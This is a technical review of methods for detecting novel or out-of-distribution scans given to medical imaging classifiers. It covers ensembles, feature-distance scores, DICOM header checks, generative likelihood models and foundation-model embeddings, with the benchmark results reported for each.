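A deep ensemble uses separate networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train several networks, typically five, on the same data with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. They average the networks' probabilities to get p̄ and define disagreement as

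D(x) = KL(p_1 ‖ p̄) + … + KL(p_M ‖ p̄), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. If two networks both give a film 50% for pneumonia and 50% for normal, the average is 50–50 and the disagreement is zero, as expected for an ordinary borderline film. If one network instead gives 90% for pneumonia and the other gives 10%, the average is still 50–50, but each network's divergence from it is 0.37, and the disagreement is their sum, 0.74. A score based only on the averaged probabilities would rate the two films as equally novel.

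Disagreement between networks does not help detect a novel scan when they all make the same mistake. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues gave letters to an ensemble trained on digits, the networks agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1. The ensemble was still less confident about the letters than Monte Carlo dropout, which classified some of them with very high confidence.

An ensemble requires training extra networks, so it is not strictly a post-hoc method. A hospital that has bought one network with fixed weights cannot train four more without the vendor's data. Monte Carlo dropout is easier to add, but it averages 53% on near-OOD images in OpenMIBOOD, the same as plain softmax.

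### Mahalanobis distance

Logits contain much less information than features. If the chest classifier with three labels has 512 features, its final layer ignores at least 509 independent directions in which those features can vary. In a smaller model with two features and one logit equal to the first feature, scans with the features (3, 0) and (3, 50) get the same logit, so no score based on logits alone can separate them. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work in which researchers altered images heavily while changing the features only in the ignored directions. The altered images resembled nothing in the training data, yet the classifier remained confident.

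Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed measuring how far a scan's features lie from those of the training data:

1. Pass every training scan through the network and record its feature vector.
2. Average the vectors of each class c to get a class centre, μ_c.
3. Compute one covariance matrix Σ for all classes. It records how much each feature varies around the class centres and which features vary together.
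4. For a new scan with features h, compute d_c² = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c) for each class, and use the smallest result as the novelty score.

Here d_c is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures displacement relative to the usual variation. Suppose a model has two uncorrelated features with variances of 4 and 0.25, so their standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. A scan that differs from the nearest class centre by 2 in the first feature only has a squared distance of 2²/4 = 1, so its distance is 1. A scan that differs by 2 in the second feature only has a squared distance of 2²/0.25 = 16, so its distance is 4. The straight-line distance is 2 for both scans, but a shift of four standard deviations is much more surprising than a shift of one. Lee and colleagues use the squared value, which ranks scans in the same order.

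Before scoring an image, they also change each pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the distance, because the distance usually falls more for familiar images than for novel ones. In a test with everyday photographs as familiar images and house numbers as novel ones, this step raised the share of novel images caught from 55% to 92%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The benefit does not always carry over to medical images. In a chest X-ray test described below, the same step raised the AUROC of a detector at the network's last hidden layer from 57.1% to only 57.4%.

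The method needs little computation once the class centres and covariance matrix are known. It does need enough training scans to invert that matrix, which is impossible with 512 features and fewer than 512 scans. It averages 79% on OpenMIBOOD's near-OOD images, far higher than the scores that use only outputs.

### Nearest neighbours

Mahalanobis distance assumes that each class's features form a single bell-shaped cloud. Pneumonia can look different between patients, so its features may form several clumps with gaps between them. A novel scan in one of those gaps could lie close to the class centre. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) found that features from classifiers of everyday photographs did not follow the assumed bell shape.

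Sun and colleagues' alternative compares a scan with individual training examples. It divides every feature vector by its length, computes the distance from the new scan to each training scan, and uses the k-th smallest distance as the novelty score. The choice of k matters for rare groups. If the training data contains 30 children's films whose features lie close together, a new child's film has a nearby tenth neighbour and gets a low score with k = 10. With k = 50, the score is higher because the fiftieth neighbour is an adult film. A hospital that wants to know about children's films would therefore prefer the larger k. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for a dataset with 10 classes and k = 200 for one with 100.

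Dividing the feature vector by its length was necessary for good results, but it removes information about how strongly the features were activated. The features (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8), so a scan that activates the pneumonia features weakly can look the same as a textbook case. Energy would usually separate them, since weaker features generally produce smaller logits.

Sun and colleagues compared the two distance methods on one photograph classifier, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. The nearest-neighbour score missed 29% of novel images on average, and Mahalanobis distance missed 38%. Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five test sets, but very poor results on the other two raised its average miss rate. Mahalanobis distance also does better on OpenMIBOOD's near-OOD images, where the nearest-neighbour score averages 72%. The nearest-neighbour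 method is also less practical because the vendor has to supply a feature vector for every training scan, whereas Mahalanobis distance needs only the centres and one matrix.

### The residual and ViM

Feature vectors rarely vary in every available dimension. A network may compute 512 features per scan, but the feature vectors of its training scans may vary mostly within a subspace of far fewer dimensions. The residual score measures how far a new scan's feature vector lies from that subspace.

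Wang and colleagues first shift the features so that the final layer needs no added constants. They then put the training features in a matrix X, with one row per scan, and find the eigenvectors of XᵀX. The eigenvectors with the D largest eigenvalues span the main subspace. Any feature vector is the sum of a part inside this subspace and a part perpendicular to it. The residual r(x) is the length of the perpendicular part. For example, if the first two features vary widely across the training scans and the third stays very close to zero, a scan with the features (5, −3, 2) has a residual of 2.

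Like the residual, Mahalanobis distance gives great weight to directions in which training scans hardly vary, and the two scores have similar averages in OpenMIBOOD (80% for the residual). They differ inside the subspace. A scan midway between the pneumonia and effusion centres can have a residual of zero even if no training scan lies near it, but its Mahalanobis distance may be large.

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines the residual with the logits. It adds an artificial class to the model, whose logit is the residual multiplied by a constant:

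z0 = α r(x), where α = (mean top logit) / (mean residual),

with both means taken over training scans. The constant puts the artificial logit on the same scale as the real ones. The ViM score is the softmax probability of the artificial class:

ViM(x) = exp(z0) / (exp(z0) + exp(z1) + … + exp(zK)).

ViM gives the classifier a "none of these" option without needing examples of unknown scans. It ranks scans in the same order as α r(x) + E(x), the scaled residual plus the energy.

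Suppose the mean top logit is 6 and the mean residual is 0.5, so α is 12. The table shows three scans.

| Logits | Residual | Artificial logit | Scaled residual plus energy | ViM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 2) | 0.5 | 6 | −0.02 | 50% |
| (6, 2) | 1.0 | 12 | 5.98 | 99.7% |
| (1, −3) | 0.5 | 6 | 4.98 | 99.3% |

Doubling the residual raises the ViM score sharply, and so do weaker logits. The typical scan in the top row scores about 50% because the constant makes the artificial logit about as large as the largest class logit. The score is therefore not the probability that the scan is novel.

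Among the methods that use only the last hidden layer and the outputs, ViM has the best average on OpenMIBOOD's near-OOD images (81%). The energy score, which is part of ViM, can also make it less accurate. Gutbrod and colleagues tested a classifier of surgical instruments on video frames with moderate smoke, which was absent from its training data. The energy score's AUROC was 24%, so it usually ranked the smoky frames as more familiar than the clear ones. They say this is why ViM did worse on these frames than the residual alone. Over moderate and heavy smoke together, however, ViM beat the residual by 72% to 57%.

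### Which layer to measure

Distance scores can use features from any layer, but most researchers use the last hidden layer, just before the logits. Early layers respond to simple properties such as edges, colour and brightness. Later layers combine these into patterns that help with the task, and they can lose information the task does not need. A change of scanner may therefore be obvious in an early layer but nearly invisible in the last one.

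Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, computed Mahalanobis distance on chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset after every operation in a network with 18 main layers. Each operation produces a stack of maps that show where in the X-ray certain patterns occur, and the researchers averaged each map to a single number.

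One team first tested detection with artificial marks. They trained a classifier to separate enlarged hearts from collapsed lungs, then added a grey square to the test films. The square was easiest to detect using features from early layers and hard to detect using those from the last hidden layer. A white ring was easiest to detect at a different depth, and layer weights that worked well for one mark made the other harder to detect.

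For a more realistic test, the team labelled half of CheXpert's frontal films by hand for pacemakers and other devices. They trained a classifier to detect pleural effusion using only films without devices, then gave it films with pacemakers. Mahalanobis distance detected the pacemaker films with an AUROC of 57.1% at the last hidden layer and 75.1% at the best layer. Softmax and Monte Carlo dropout both scored 58%, and an ensemble of three networks scored 60%. A radiologist would notice a pacemaker at once, but training a network only to find fluid does little to make it represent one. In another test, the team trained the classifier only on men's films and treated women's films as novel. The AUROC was 55.6% at the last hidden layer and 72.2% at the best layer, which was not the same layer as for pacemakers.

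The figures for the best layer are optimistic because the team chose that layer by looking at the test results. A hospital cannot choose a layer this way for a kind of scan it has never received. Adding up the distances from all layers avoids having to choose one, but scored only 64.5% for pacemakers. Leaving out the last hidden layer, where distance is usually measured, raised this to 71.4%.

Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest using several detectors instead of one. They divide the network into four sections, add up standardised distances within each, and flag a film if any of the four totals exceeds its threshold. On pacemakers and women's films together, this method had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and the share of ordinary films accepted) of 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for the best weighted sum. The thresholds came from a search over the same kinds of novel film, so this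 result is an upper limit. Four detectors also produce more false alarms than one. If each flagged 5% of ordinary films independently, 18.5% of ordinary films would be flagged.

Lee and colleagues had already proposed a weighted sum over layers, with weights learned from examples of novel images. It has the highest near-OOD average in OpenMIBOOD, 96%, but Gutbrod and colleagues warn that this figure may be misleading. With their classifier for detecting dividing cells in microscope images of tumours, the weighted sum separated novel images from familiar ones almost perfectly when the species, cell type and scanner had all changed, but did much worse when only the cell type was new and the images came from the same scanner and institution. The early layers were apparently detecting differences in equipment. Hong and colleagues' survey describes the same pattern for Mahalanobis methods generally,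 which tend to do well on a new type of scan or body region and poorly on a new disease.

Deeper layers sometimes detect novel images better than early ones. In *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging Using Multi-Exit Class Activation Maps*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) train a network with four outputs, or exits, at different depths. Each exit produces a map of the regions that support the predicted class. The method combines the maps, hides those regions and measures how much the features change. A small change suggests that the prediction did not depend on any particular part of the image, so the image is probably novel. With chest X-rays as the novel images and thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, the earliest exit alone missed 56% of the X-rays, the deepest missed 1.4%, and all four together missed 0.3%. However, the familiar images were skin photographs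 and tissue slides, which look nothing like X-rays. The extra exits also require special training, so a hospital could not add this method to an existing model.

### When a new disease has the features of an old one

All the feature scores assume that novel scans have unusual features, so they can miss a novel scan whose features resemble those of the training scans. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. The dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%. Training didn't require the network to learn how cats differ from dogs, because it could separate cats from vehicles by fur, ears and legs, which dogs also have.

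The 2018 chest classifier could treat COVID-19 in the same way. Hazy patches in the lungs are enough to separate pneumonia from its other two classes, so the network may give a COVID-19 film nearly the same features as a bacterial pneumonia. If two scans have identical features h, any score computed from h is also identical, whatever its formula. This applies to Mahalanobis distance, nearest-neighbour distance and the residual, and also to softmax, energy and ViM, because the logits they use depend on the image only through h.

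A classifier can be more confident on novel images than on familiar ones. Gutbrod and colleagues used videos of gallbladder surgery to train a classifier to recognise instruments, including a gripping tool called a grasper. When they gave it frames from robotic kidney surgery on pigs, most of the new images had features close to the grasper class. Among images that the classifier labelled as graspers, the average top probability was 94% for the robotic surgery and 79% for the familiar videos. A detector that flags low confidence would tend to pick out the familiar images among these rather than the novel ones.

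Li and colleagues estimated how much of the error comes from overlap between familiar and novel features in four networks trained on everyday photographs. They trained a linear classifier to separate the two, using labelled examples of both, which a real detector would not have. The classifier still made errors on the harder datasets, and Li and colleagues call these errors irreducible. That is slightly too strong, since a more flexible classifier might find a boundary that a linear one cannot, but the test suggests that the features lack much of the information needed to tell familiar from novel.

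A second problem is that useful differences can be lost among irrelevant ones. When Li and colleagues limited Mahalanobis distance to the feature directions that best exposed a particular novel dataset, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But in one network, the directions that helped with one dataset worsened detection of two others. As Anthony and Kamnitsas found with layers, the right choice depends on the kind of novelty, which nobody knows in advance.

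*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation for why medical models may be especially prone to overlap. In a dataset of only chest X-rays, knowing that an image is an X-ray does not help predict its label. The paper models training as a trade-off that keeps information about the label and discards everything else. Under this model, the ideal network retains no information about the type of image if the features that identify the type are independent of those that identify the class. A photograph of something else could then pass as an X-ray if it contained the right patterns.

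Real networks do not go that far. In the paper's own example, models trained on medical images had an FPR@95 of 53% when given handwritten digits. That is poor for such an easy task, but guessing would give 95%, so the models must have kept some information about the type of image. In OpenMIBOOD, Mahalanobis distance, the residual and ViM all separated heart and abdominal MRI from a model's usual brain scans with an AUROC of 100%. Yang and colleagues extend their theory to allow for partial loss of information, which fits these results better than the strict version.

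Training more networks on the same labels does not necessarily help, because those labels don't require any of them to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonias. Earlier layers might still contain some trace of the difference, as they did for pacemakers. But a faint trace has to stand out from differences in exposure, positioning and body size, which also change the features in those layers and occur in every ordinary week of scans.

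## Which detectors work separately from the model?

A hospital can't compute logit or feature scores if the product it bought returns only an answer, but it can still examine each scan before the model receives it. Some separate detectors read the text saved with the image. Others use a reference collection to learn what ordinary scans look like.

A hospital usually does not have the vendor's training data. If it uses its own archive as the reference instead, the detector measures how unusual a scan is for the hospital, which may differ from how unusual it is for the model. For example, if the archive contains thousands of children's films, the detector will rate a child's film as ordinary even if the model was trained only on adults' films.

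### Rules for the file header

Scanners save images in a standard format called DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine). The header of each file has fields for the type of imaging, the body part, the patient's age, the machine and its settings. Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *RAISE*, a proposed safety process for radiology AI, list four checks on incoming scans:

- The type of imaging, such as X-ray, CT or MRI, is the one the model expects.
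- The body-part field matches the model's intended use.
- The scanner characteristics, resolution and use of contrast agent are within specified bounds.
- Noise, motion artefacts, foreign bodies and image contrast are within the vendor's limits.

The list has no rule on age, although a product meant only for adults needs one. Nearly 700 AI products were on the market at the time, and Cardoso and colleagues argue that building separate checks for each would cost too much. They propose putting the checks in the shared platform that sends scans to all of a hospital's AI products.

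For the 2018 chest classifier, a few rules that check the image header would stop three of the four novel films. They would reject the knee film for its body part, the child's film for the patient's age, and the film from the new detector for its machine model. The COVID-19 film would pass because a new disease doesn't change the header. These rules need few resources and give staff a reason for each rejection, so they are a sensible first filter.

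Detectors that read the image header work only if the header is right. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* reports that, of 22,274 headers checked, only 56.5% gave the projection (frontal or side view) in the series description. Relying on those descriptions would have mislabelled 364 side views as frontal. A rule that required the word "frontal" in this field would therefore reject thousands of usable films and still admit hundreds of side views. In the CheXstray tests, side views made the model much less accurate.

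The body part field is also unreliable. *Large-Scale Integration of DICOM Metadata into HL7-FHIR for Medical Research* attributes some of the errors to preset protocols, because staff sometimes choose one designed for another region to suit the patient's anatomy, and the header can then name the wrong region. In MRI, *Magnetic Resonance Imaging Sequence Identification Using a Metadata Learning Approach* cites an earlier report of false headers in over 15% of images. Its own check of two research programmes found that nearly half the sequences lacked a sequence name.

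A wrong header can also cause the mistake that the rule should catch. If routing software uses the body-part field to choose a model, a knee film labelled "chest" goes to the chest model and passes a rule that checks the same field.

Software can identify the body part from the pixels instead of the header. The classifier in *Deep Learning Body Region Classification of MRI and CT Examinations* had a sensitivity of about 92% for both MRI and CT. In *Evaluation of standardized DICOM labels assigned by a hybrid AI tool*, the tool labelled the type of imaging correctly for all 42 head CT studies, but only 36 of the 41 body part labels it assigned were correct. A filter that relied only on this tool would reject about one head CT in eight. It may be safer to have a person check the scan whenever the header and the software's label disagree.

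### Rebuilding the scan with an autoencoder

An autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it, can serve as a novelty detector if it learns only from ordinary scans. The novelty score is the reconstruction error, the sum of squared differences between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones:

s(x) = Σ (x_i − x̂_i)².

An autoencoder is expected to rebuild familiar anatomy well and unfamiliar anatomy badly. Suppose each image has two pixels, which are always equal in ordinary images and range from 2 to 6. A simple autoencoder can store the average of the two pixels and use it to rebuild both. It rebuilds (5, 5) perfectly. It turns (5, 1) into (3, 3), and the squared error of 4 + 4 = 8 marks the image as novel. But it also rebuilds (100, 100) perfectly, so it misses that image even though it is far brighter than any ordinary one.

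Real autoencoders are more complicated but can fail in the same way. Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, note that generative models can often rebuild abnormal medical images faithfully. A shorter code makes this harder, but it also blurs fine detail in ordinary scans, which raises their reconstruction error. Zamzmi and colleagues at the FDA combine an autoencoder with control charts.

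### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow estimates directly how probable an image is. It is a reversible network f that turns an image x into a list z with the same number of values. Training adjusts f so that ordinary images produce values of z that follow a standard bell curve. The log-likelihood of an image is then

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det(∂f/∂x)|.

The first term measures how ordinary z is under the bell curve. The second corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. Suppose an image is a single brightness value, and ordinary values have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. The flow is f(x) = (x − 10)/2, and its derivative is 1/2. A brightness of 10 gives z = 0 and a log-likelihood of −0.92 − 0.69 = −1.61. A brightness of 16 gives z = 3 and a log-likelihood of −5.42 − 0.69 = −6.11, so it looks more novel.

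Real images have thousands of values, so the determinant would be slow to compute for an arbitrary network. Many flows therefore use coupling layers, which leave some values unchanged and use them to compute how to scale and shift the rest. Such a layer is easy to reverse, and its log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the scaling factors.

### Why foreign images can look more probable

Bishop proposed in 1994 to reject inputs with a low estimated density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this idea with modern generative models and found that it could fail badly. They trained a flow model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers. They measured bits per dimension, which is lower for images the model rates as more probable. New photographs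 of animals and vehicles averaged 3.46, and the house numbers averaged 2.39. Each image has 3,072 values, so the model rated the house numbers as more probable by about 3,300 bits per image.

A flow trained on pictures of clothes likewise assigned a higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothes. Two other kinds of generative model did the same, and averaging five flows did not help. A flow trained on house numbers did not assign a higher likelihood to the animals and vehicles, so the effect runs in only one direction. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all.

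Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by the spread of the pixel values. The house numbers have roughly the same average values as CIFAR-10 but vary less, so they lie nearer the middle of the distribution. The effect is easy to calculate for one pixel. Suppose a model fits the ordinary values perfectly with a bell curve of variance σ_p², and foreign values have the same mean but a smaller variance σ_q². On average, the foreign values have the higher log-likelihood, by

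(σ_p² − σ_q²) / (2σ_p²).

With variances of 4 and 1, the difference is 3/8, or 0.375, per pixel. Over a chest film of 224 × 224 pixels, it would add up to about 19,000 if the pixels were independent. Pixels in real images are not independent, but the effect is in the same direction. When the researchers faded photographs towards grey, the likelihood rose. A washed-out or nearly blank X-ray could therefore be scored as very familiar.

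The most probable image can be very different from a typical one, and the result seems paradoxical because people expect the two to be alike. In a bell curve with 50,176 independent dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable point is the all-average image, a flat grey film. But nearly all samples lie about 224 units away from it (the square root of 50,176).

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use an identity from earlier work that makes the cause explicit. If P is the distribution of ordinary images, Q that of foreign images and p the model, then

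(average log p over P) − (average log p over Q) = KL(Q ‖ p) − KL(P ‖ p) + H(Q) − H(P).

H is entropy, which is higher for more varied images. In the one-pixel example the model is perfect, so KL(P ‖ p) is zero. KL(Q ‖ p) is 0.318 and the difference in entropy is −0.693, which gives −0.375, the same result as before with the sign reversed. Fitting the ordinary images better therefore cannot solve the problem, because even a perfect model assigns higher probability to foreign images than to ordinary ones if the foreign images are simple enough.

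### Attempts to repair the likelihood

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists five fixes for likelihood-based detection that researchers have tried since 2018. One divides an image's likelihood by its likelihood under a second model, which captures general background statistics. Another corrects for the image's complexity, measured for example by its compressed file size. A third, the typicality test, flags likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low. A fourth combines several models and penalises disagreement between them. The last measures how much the likelihood rises when the model is retuned to that one image.

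Abdi and colleagues tested a flow called Glow on six medical datasets. On far-OOD images, which came from other datasets and usually from another type of imaging, Glow had an average AUROC of 35.4%, so it usually ranked the foreign images as more familiar than images like those it was trained on. Using a typicality score to repair this raised the average to 86.2%. On near-OOD images, which came from the same dataset but belonged to classes missing from training, the score raised the average from 56.3% to 77.3%. The repair was unreliable, however, and reached only 57.3% on far-OOD images when the dataset was COVID-19 X-rays.

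Stopping training early is another option. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained flows mostly detect novel images better than fully trained ones, especially when those images are very different from the training data. But stopping early does not remove the paradox, since Nalisnick and colleagues' flow gave higher likelihoods to house numbers than to images like its training data at every stage of training that they recorded.

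Kim and Yoon propose adding random noise to images before the flow scores them. A network pretrained on everyday photographs first measures how similar each image is to stored ordinary ones. Less similar images get more noise, which increases their entropy and so lowers their likelihood. The method worked about as well when the researchers gave the flow only the noise. The flow's only information about the image was then the amount of noise, which the pretrained network had determined, so the flow appears to do little more than measure similarity indirectly.

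A more direct solution is to estimate the likelihood of an image's features instead of its pixels. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 pixels, and it also assigned a higher likelihood to the house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. When they trained it on features from a classifier, the house numbers became less likely than the CIFAR-10 images.

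### A flow trained on medical features

*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows* (Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues, 2025) applied a normalizing flow to features from all five stages of a classifier. The flow is a separate network and leaves the classifier unchanged, but it needs the classifier's internal features. A hospital whose product doesn't expose those features would have to use features from another network.

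For their first test, the team trained the classifier on horizontal slices of abdominal CT scans. The flow's AUROC was 93.8% over all novel images, compared with 88.1% for ViM. Its AUROC was 100% on far-OOD images (tissue slides, skin, retinas and blood cells) and 90.2% on images the team called near-OOD. The near-OOD group included two sets of chest X-rays, which most researchers would call far-OOD for an abdominal CT model, and the flow scored 98% and 99% on them. It scored only 78.2% and 85.8% on slices of the same organs cut in the other two directions.

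The second test is closer to hospital practice. The classifier graded brain tumours on one type of adult MRI, and the team had 274 training scans. The flow's overall AUROC was 84.6%, compared with 80.9% for Mahalanobis distance and 46.6% for softmax. It varied greatly with what had changed:

| What changed | Examples | Flow's average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Organ | Abdominal MRI, spine MRI | 100% |
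| Type of imaging | CT, other MRI settings | 94.4% |
| Image quality | Motion, noise, low resolution | 91.0% |
| Patients | Children, patients in sub-Saharan Africa | 70.3% |
| Diagnosis | Stroke, epilepsy surgery, healthy brains | 68.4% |

Only the change of organ is clearly far-OOD. The unseen diagnoses are the standard near-OOD case, and the detector scored 59.0% on stroke alone, not much better than guessing. To catch 95% of all the novel scans, it would also have had to flag 68% of the ordinary ones.

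### Following the path from scan to noise

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. At each noise level t, its network estimates the score, ∇ log p_t(x), the direction of change that would make a noisy image more probable. Developers can use such a model as a reconstruction detector by adding noise to a scan, having the model remove it, and comparing the result with the original. In Abdi and colleagues' comparison, one such method needed 100 passes through the network and 940 milliseconds per image on a fast graphics processor. Its average AUROC was 75.8% on near-OOD images and 77.4% on far-OOD images.

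The team's own method skips the reconstruction. It moves the image towards noise in five steps and records the network's estimate at each one. It then combines the size of the summed estimates and the size of their summed changes between steps, which reflects how the path bends, into a single number. The team fits a curve to the numbers from ordinary validation images and flags any image whose number is rare. Like the typicality test, this can catch unusually low numbers as well as unusually high ones. The method takes 55 milliseconds.

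The method averaged 83.3% on near-OOD images and 93.7% on far-OOD images across the six datasets. The strongest earlier method, an energy-based model trained with synthetic outliers, averaged 79.8% and 97.9%, but it had results for only four of the datasets. On those four, the new method averaged 80.9% and 97.8%, so the two are nearly equal, but the new method doesn't need synthetic outliers.

It also doesn't need a new diffusion model for each kind of scan. A model trained on bowel tissue slides detected unseen blood-cell classes with an AUROC of 89.6%, slightly higher than the 88.6% from a model trained on ordinary blood cells. This works because only the final curve has to match the ordinary images. The pretraining data still mattered, as a model trained on everyday photographs scored 59.7% and one trained on a mixture of medical colour images scored 77.5%.

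Some of the near-OOD tests are less relevant to a deployed model than they seem. In the pneumonia test, the ordinary X-rays came from healthy patients and the novel ones from patients with pneumonia, so the detector was finding disease, as in anomaly detection.

### Learning from example outliers

Developers can also collect examples of unwanted images and train a detector to recognise them. In outlier exposure, they add these examples to the diagnostic network's training data, typically training it to give every class the same probability for them. This changes the network's weights, so it is unsuitable for a deployed model. A separate filter that classifies images as wanted or unwanted leaves those weights unchanged.

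*A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, from the medical AI company VUNO, compares two such filters for retinal photographs. The first computes 39 hand-designed features, such as how round the bright area is and whether the corners are dark, and passes them to 100 decision trees. The second is a standard neural network. The study used about 61,000 images. Most of the unwanted ones were far-OOD, including brain MRI, chest X-rays and skin photographs. Others were retinal images of another type, which are arguably near-OOD.

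Both filters, the decision trees and the network, had an AUROC of 100%. At the lowest resolution tested, the trees were 99.9% accurate on the external test set and the network was 99.7% accurate. On an ordinary processor, the trees took 31 milliseconds per image and the network took 183. But the network spent 173 of those milliseconds loading the model and the image, and a hospital server could load the model once and keep it in memory. The remaining steps took 10 milliseconds for the network and 16 for the trees, so the difference in speed may not matter in practice. The trees need less memory, though, and their decisions are easier to explain.

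Perfect scores on far-OOD images are plausible, because a retinal photograph is a coloured disc on a black background, but they do not show that either filter would recognise a new kind of unwanted image. The study describes its external data as unused in training, yet it lists the skin and colonoscopy collections under both training and external testing. The other unwanted images in the external test were wide-field retinal photographs, a type also present in training.

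*Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how much outlier exposure depends on the choice of outliers. The study compared many detectors for a model that distinguishes the two most common types of lung cancer, and used 516 kidney cancer slides as the outliers for outlier exposure. On one set of pancreatic cancer slides, outlier exposure had an AUROC of 87.7%, compared with 80.7% for plain softmax. On colon cancer slides from another collection, it was barely better than softmax (79.2% against 77.9%). It reached only 69.4% on rare lung cancers, evidently because they look little like kidney cancer, while Mahalanobis distance reached 79.7% without any outliers.

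Training on synthetic outliers removes the need to collect real ones, but it doesn't guarantee good detection. In Abdi and colleagues' comparison, two classifiers trained this way averaged only 53% and 60% on near-OOD images, while the energy-based model reached about 80%.

### Distances between foundation-model embeddings

Foundation models are large networks that learn from broad collections of data, often without labels, and can be reused for many tasks. The feature vector that such a network produces for an image is called an embedding. A hospital can run a foundation model itself, compute embeddings for a reference collection and for each new scan, and apply nearest-neighbour distance or the residual score. The hospital needs nothing from the vendor, although a description of the training data would help.

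The embeddings may also preserve details, such as pacemakers, that a narrow classifier tends to lose.

Ding and colleagues tested this on small patches of lymph-node slides. Patches without tumour were the ordinary images and patches with tumour were the novel ones, so this is a near-OOD test, although again one of finding disease. They combined three foundation models with three detection methods:

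| Foundation model | Nearest neighbour | Residual | Diffusion likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI, trained on pathology slides | 88.4% | 89.1% | 89.4% |
| A smaller pathology model | 85.3% | 75.8% | 81.5% |
| DINO, trained on everyday photographs | 60.8% | 61.1% | 61.3% |

Replacing DINO with UNI raised the AUROC by nearly 30 points, while the choice of method changed it by about one point at most with either model. A hospital should therefore probably look for a foundation model trained on its own type of image before it compares distance formulas. Nearest-neighbour distance is much simpler than a diffusion model and was nearly as good with UNI.

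### Matching an image to text

Vision-language models are foundation models that learn from images paired with captions. Training gives an image and its caption similar embeddings, so a short text can represent a class. For the 2018 chest classifier, a hospital could write "a chest X-ray with pneumonia" and similar prompts for the other two classes, then compute the cosine similarity between a film and each prompt, which is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. If an ordinary film has similarities of 0.42, 0.38 and 0.30, and a knee film has 0.12, 0.11 and 0.10, a threshold on the highest similarity separates them. Researchers have benchmarked medical versions of these models as novelty detectors.

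Yue, Treanor and colleagues (2026), in *DBMF*, combine text matching with Mahalanobis distance for endoscopy images. They train their own encoders on labelled ordinary images, so the method is separate from the deployed model but takes some work to set up. With similarities s_1 to s_K to the K known classes, the text part of the score is

S_t = (s_1 + … + s_K) − 2 max s_i.

Similarities of 5, 1 and 0 give 6 − 10 = −4, which indicates a familiar image with one clear match. Similarities of 2, 2 and 2 give 6 − 4 = 2, which counts as more novel. Oddly, an image with similarities of 0, 0 and 0 scores 0, so it looks less novel than one that matches every class moderately. The Mahalanobis part may make up for this. The method standardises both parts and adds them, with a weight on the second part.

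The tests were near-OOD, with healthy tissue and normal landmarks as the ordinary images and disease or treatment as the novel ones. On the Kvasir-v2 dataset, the better version of the method had an AUROC of 94.6%, about the same as Mahalanobis distance alone in an ordinary classifier (94.5%). On GastroVision, a harder dataset with more classes, it reached 85.8%, compared with 82.0% for the next best method. Either part alone scored about 82%, so adding the text helped. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary GastroVision images, the method still missed 52% of the novel ones, while the next best method missed 77%.

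### One example slide and a few words

Kahya and colleagues' own detector, ZIO, requires no training. It uses existing vision-language models for pathology, one of which can represent a whole slide as a single embedding. For the lung cancer model, it works as follows:

1. Write prompts for each known cancer, with synonyms, and average their text embeddings.
2. Compute the image embedding of one example slide per cancer.
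3. Average the text and image embeddings with equal weight to get a prototype for each cancer.
4. Compare a new slide with every prototype, and flag it if even the highest cosine similarity is low.

The team tested ZIO on over 14,700 slides from five collections and compared it with 40 other detectors. The table shows some of the results for whole-slide embeddings, with Mahalanobis distance for comparison.

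| Novel slides | Type | ZIO | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glioblastoma (a brain cancer) | Far-OOD | 98.9% | 94.9% |
| Colon cancer | Near-OOD | 98.8% | 94.9% |
| Pancreatic cancer | Near-OOD | 96.6% | 91.1% |
| Benign lung changes that resemble cancer | Near-OOD, same organ | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Rare lung cancers | Near-OOD, same organ | 87.0% | 79.7% |

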